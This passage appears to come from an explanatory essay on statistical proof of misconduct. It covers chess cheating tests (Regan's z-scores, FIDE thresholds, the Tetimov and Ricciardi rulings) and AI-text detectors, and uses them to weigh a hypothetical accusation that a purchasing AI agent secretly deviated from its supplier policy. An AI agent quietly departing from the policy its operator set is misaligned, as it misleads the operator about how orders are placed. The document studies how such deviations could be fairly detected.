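Chess tribunals hear cases much closer to the accusation against the purchasing agent. The players' moves are on record, and chess programs, called engines, can now beat any human. A player who secretly receives moves from an engine will choose the move it ranks highest more often than expected. But no single move proves cheating, because an honest player could have found it too.

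A high rate of matches with a chess engine does not prove cheating on its own. The FIDE Ethics Commission's *Motivation*, which gives the reasons for two rulings it made in 2017, describes an accusation against Vladimir Kramnik during the 2006 world championship. His opponent's manager complained that about 78% of Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the program Fritz 9. Most of the 32 moves that mattered were forced, so any strong player would have made them. The opponent and his manager had no estimate of how often Kramnik would have matched the program without cheating, and FIDE punished them both for making an unsubstantiated accusation.

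Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, built a model that supplies this estimate. A chess engine first evaluates the available moves in each position. The model then gives each move a probability, based on those evaluations and on the moves that players with similar ratings chose in thousands of earlier games. (A rating measures playing strength and is calculated from past results.) A move that is clearly best gets a high probability, and moves that are about equally good get similar probabilities.

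Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player. The same probabilities give the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that expectation by chance. The result of the test is a z-score:

z = (actual number − expected number)/standard deviation

The expected number of orders to A is 10 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.24, so the purchasing agent's 18 orders to A give a z-score of about 3.6.

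Regan calculates three z-scores for a player. The move-matching test counts agreement with the engine's first choice. The equal-top-value test takes positions where several moves tie for best and checks whether the player chose one of them. The average scaled difference measures how much worse the player's moves were than the engine's best ones, in fractions of a pawn. He combines the three into one weighted score. He leaves out the first eight moves of each game, later moves that follow known openings, and positions where one side is far ahead. He also lowers the scores somewhat because a player's successive decisions are not fully independent.

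A rival who searches a chess game for signs of cheating can make the same mistake as an accuser who reads an agent's log before choosing an alternative policy. As Regan explains in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an engine's top choice changes as it calculates, so the rival may count a match whenever the player's move is briefly on top. The rival may also pick out the one stretch of moves that matches best. Regan's screening test avoids this by using fixed settings and, by default, turns 9 to 60 of every game. A high screening score leads only to the full test, which often clears players by showing that the best moves in their positions were unusually obvious.

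### A presumption of cheating

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume that a player cheated if the combined z-score is above 4.25 in online chess or 5.00 in games over the board. The player must then rebut the presumption and show innocence. These thresholds apply when there is no other evidence, but a score of 2.50 or more may support other evidence. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already contained the presumption. In 2026 the FIDE Fair Play Commission's website listed only the 2022 rules as archived, which suggests that the 2024 rules were still current.

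The two thresholds differ because cheating is much more common online. Regan puts the rate at about one player in 50 online and one in 10,000 over the board, though perhaps as high as one in 5,000. If every cheat scores above the threshold, Bayes' theorem gives these odds:

| Type of chess | Threshold | Honest performances above it | Odds that a player above it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1,900 to 1 |
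| Over the board | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 |
| Over the board | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 to 1 |
| Over the board | 2.50 | 1 in 160 | 1 to 62 |

FIDE's own estimate for the online threshold is lower, about 1,000 to 1, which it considers enough for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof in sports law that lies between the civil and criminal standards. The table also shows why a score of 2.50 can only support other evidence. Over the board, a player with no stronger evidence against them than that score is probably honest.

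FIDE therefore uses a group frequency only to set the threshold, which is the same for everyone who plays in the same type of event, whatever their nationality or their club's record. Under FIDE's rule for over-the-board chess, the purchasing agent's 18 orders out of 20 could support other evidence but would not create a presumption. Its 36 orders out of 40 would create one, because they give a z-score of 5.06.

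The most extreme figures rest on the assumption that honest players' scores follow the bell curve even at its far end. About 1,000 performances are published in an ordinary week of chess, so under that assumption a score of 5 should come up by chance about once in sixty years. Nobody has enough games to check that rate directly. Testing a claim that a policy picks each of two suppliers half the time doesn't require this assumption. As long as the choices are independent, the chance of every possible count can be calculated from the claimed rate.

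### Tetimov and Ricciardi

After nine rounds of a 2014 tournament in Benidorm, Ivan Tetimov was leading with seven wins and two draws against players of about his own strength. He had kept his thumb over his left ear for the last two hours of his ninth game. Afterwards he let the arbiter inspect his right ear but not his left. Regan's official test gave him a z-score of about 4.5, a level that one in 300,000 honest performances would reach. The FIDE Ethics Commission found him guilty and banned him for two years. It said it might have had to acquit him without the statistics.

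Arcangelo Ricciardi's case depended less on statistics. At a tournament in Imperia in 2015, he kept a thick shirt buttoned up in a hot room, blinked rapidly before his moves and set off a metal detector. Officials found a pendant wired to a small box under his armpit. He called it a lucky charm and refused to let them examine it. His z-score was about 4.4. The commission first described the statistics as decisive in both cases, but it later wrote that the other evidence against Ricciardi was "probably sufficient" by itself. He also received a two-year ban.

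Both rulings uphold what would be a policy charge against an agent, since neither specifies which moves came from a computer. They also treat the z-score as evidence the accused must answer. A player could do so by offering a different analysis, disputing the rating that Regan used or showing that he had prepared the moves at home. Neither accused player came to the hearing or offered a rival analysis. The commission also called a second expert, the mathematician Mark Watkins, who supported Regan's approach but said that a high score should not be a litmus test for guilt.

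The commission warned that the odds attached to a z-score are not the odds that the player was honest. Yet it reported Regan's view that the likelihood of fair play by Tetimov was below 1 in 300,000. The score alone doesn't support so low a probability. If one player in 10,000 cheats over the board, the score gives odds of about 30 to 1 that Tetimov cheated, a probability of about 97%. His behaviour raises the odds further, to about 300 to 1 if cheats are ten times as likely as honest players to act as he did.

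The choice of engine also mattered. Three of the four engines gave Tetimov a score of 4.5 or more, but Stockfish gave 3.00, a score that about one in 740 honest performances would reach. With the same rate of cheating, he would probably be innocent on that score alone. The commission called it "slightly anomalous" and relied on the other three. Regan had calibrated his model mainly on one of those, Rybka, which is a reason to prefer Rybka's result. Still, the gap shows how much can depend on details of the model. Under the 2024 rules, neither player's official score would be high enough for a presumption. The scores could only support the other evidence, which is how the commission used them.

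### Disqualified without a finding

FIDE has also punished players while declining to say that they cheated. In 2021 it disqualified 20 of almost 900 players from its online university championships, under rules that allowed no appeal and stated that such a decision was not proof of actual cheating. In *Unfair play*, the grandmaster McShane (2021) called this position "legally cautious" but "morally empty". He also complained that FIDE's panel mentioned statistics and other evidence but released almost no details. Iulija Osmak lost a title although only two of the four panel members voted against her, while one voted in her favour and one abstained.

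A fixed charge on agents that send too many orders to supplier A would also be a penalty without a finding of guilt, but an operator who agrees to the charge knows exactly what triggers it. Osmak could not check the evidence. The disclaimer protected FIDE more than her, because spectators were bound to take her disqualification as an accusation.

### Software that detects AI writing

Universities have used weaker statistics against students. AI-text detectors score how closely writing resembles a language model's output, many of them by measuring how predictable the wording is. In July 2025 the student ombudsman for England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, published four cases about students accused of using AI. According to Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*, the Office upheld three of the complaints at least in part.

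One student, who spoke English as a second language, told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman found that the university had never considered whether its Turnitin detector might be less reliable for such students. Another university did not show a student the evidence before questioning them. An autistic student received a penalty but was later cleared. The same software had already wrongly flagged an earlier piece of that student's work.

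These decisions criticise how universities used the scores but don't set a general rule that a score can never be enough. Turnitin's chief product officer has said its scores should not be the sole basis for misconduct proceedings. Some universities have stopped using Turnitin's detector, including Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin in January 2026.

The basic weakness of AI-text detectors is their model of how innocent people write. When researchers tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people who had learned English as a second language, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% as machine-written. They were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. People who write carefully in a second language tend to use common words and simple patterns, which the software treats as signs of machine writing.

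Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* notes that detectors' results vary widely. One study of 160 genuine assignments found no false positives, though a sample of that size can't exclude a true rate of nearly 2%. Turnitin reported a false positive rate of about 1% when it launched its detector. Vanderbilt University, which had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, calculated that this rate could mean 750 false accusations and switched the detector off. FIDE's online threshold would produce about one false accusation in 75,000 honest performances.

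A survey that Do cites found that 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text into their assessed work. Suppose that 12% of papers contain such text and a detector catches 80% of them:

| Genuine papers that the detector flags | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a flagged paper contains AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 92% |
| 61% | 1.3 | 15% |

If a university assumes the first row when the second is true for a particular student, it will treat almost worthless evidence as strong proof, because it is wrong about how innocent people like that student write.

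The same mistake is possible with AI agents whose operators never stated any probabilities. The accuser then has to test a compliant agent to estimate normal behaviour, and the test conditions may differ from those the accused agent worked under. In the coin-flip experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT 5.1 was far more biased in English than in Chinese. An auditor who measured normal behaviour in Chinese would find the same model's English results suspicious.

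### What the accused can show in reply

FIDE approved Regan's model and published its thresholds before applying them to a player, and it lets the player respond. The universities that lost before the ombudsman had often skipped at least one of these steps. Courts are less exact about thresholds. The English judges in *Tsekiri* referred to a match of one in a billion "or similar" and said the rest depended on the facts of each case.

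How much the accused has to prove also differs. Hertz faced a figure of 90% and only had to produce some evidence, while the plaintiffs kept the burden of proof. A chess player above the threshold faces odds of hundreds or thousands to one and must show innocence. Asking more of the accused when the statistical evidence is stronger makes sense only if innocent people can get the evidence they need. Hertz had its daily log sheets, and a student may have drafts and a version history. But Jones could not be expected to know how his DNA might have reached a grenade through somebody else, and an honest player who had the best week of their life may have no evidence that they played fairly.

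The operator of the purchasing agent is closer to Hertz, because it can keep the inputs, the error messages and the agent's random draws. If a tribunal had announced its threshold and told operators which records to keep, it could reasonably presume a deviation from the policy when 36 of 40 orders went to A, and expect the operator to produce those records. Without that notice, an operator that followed its policy exactly might have no more evidence to offer than the chess player had.
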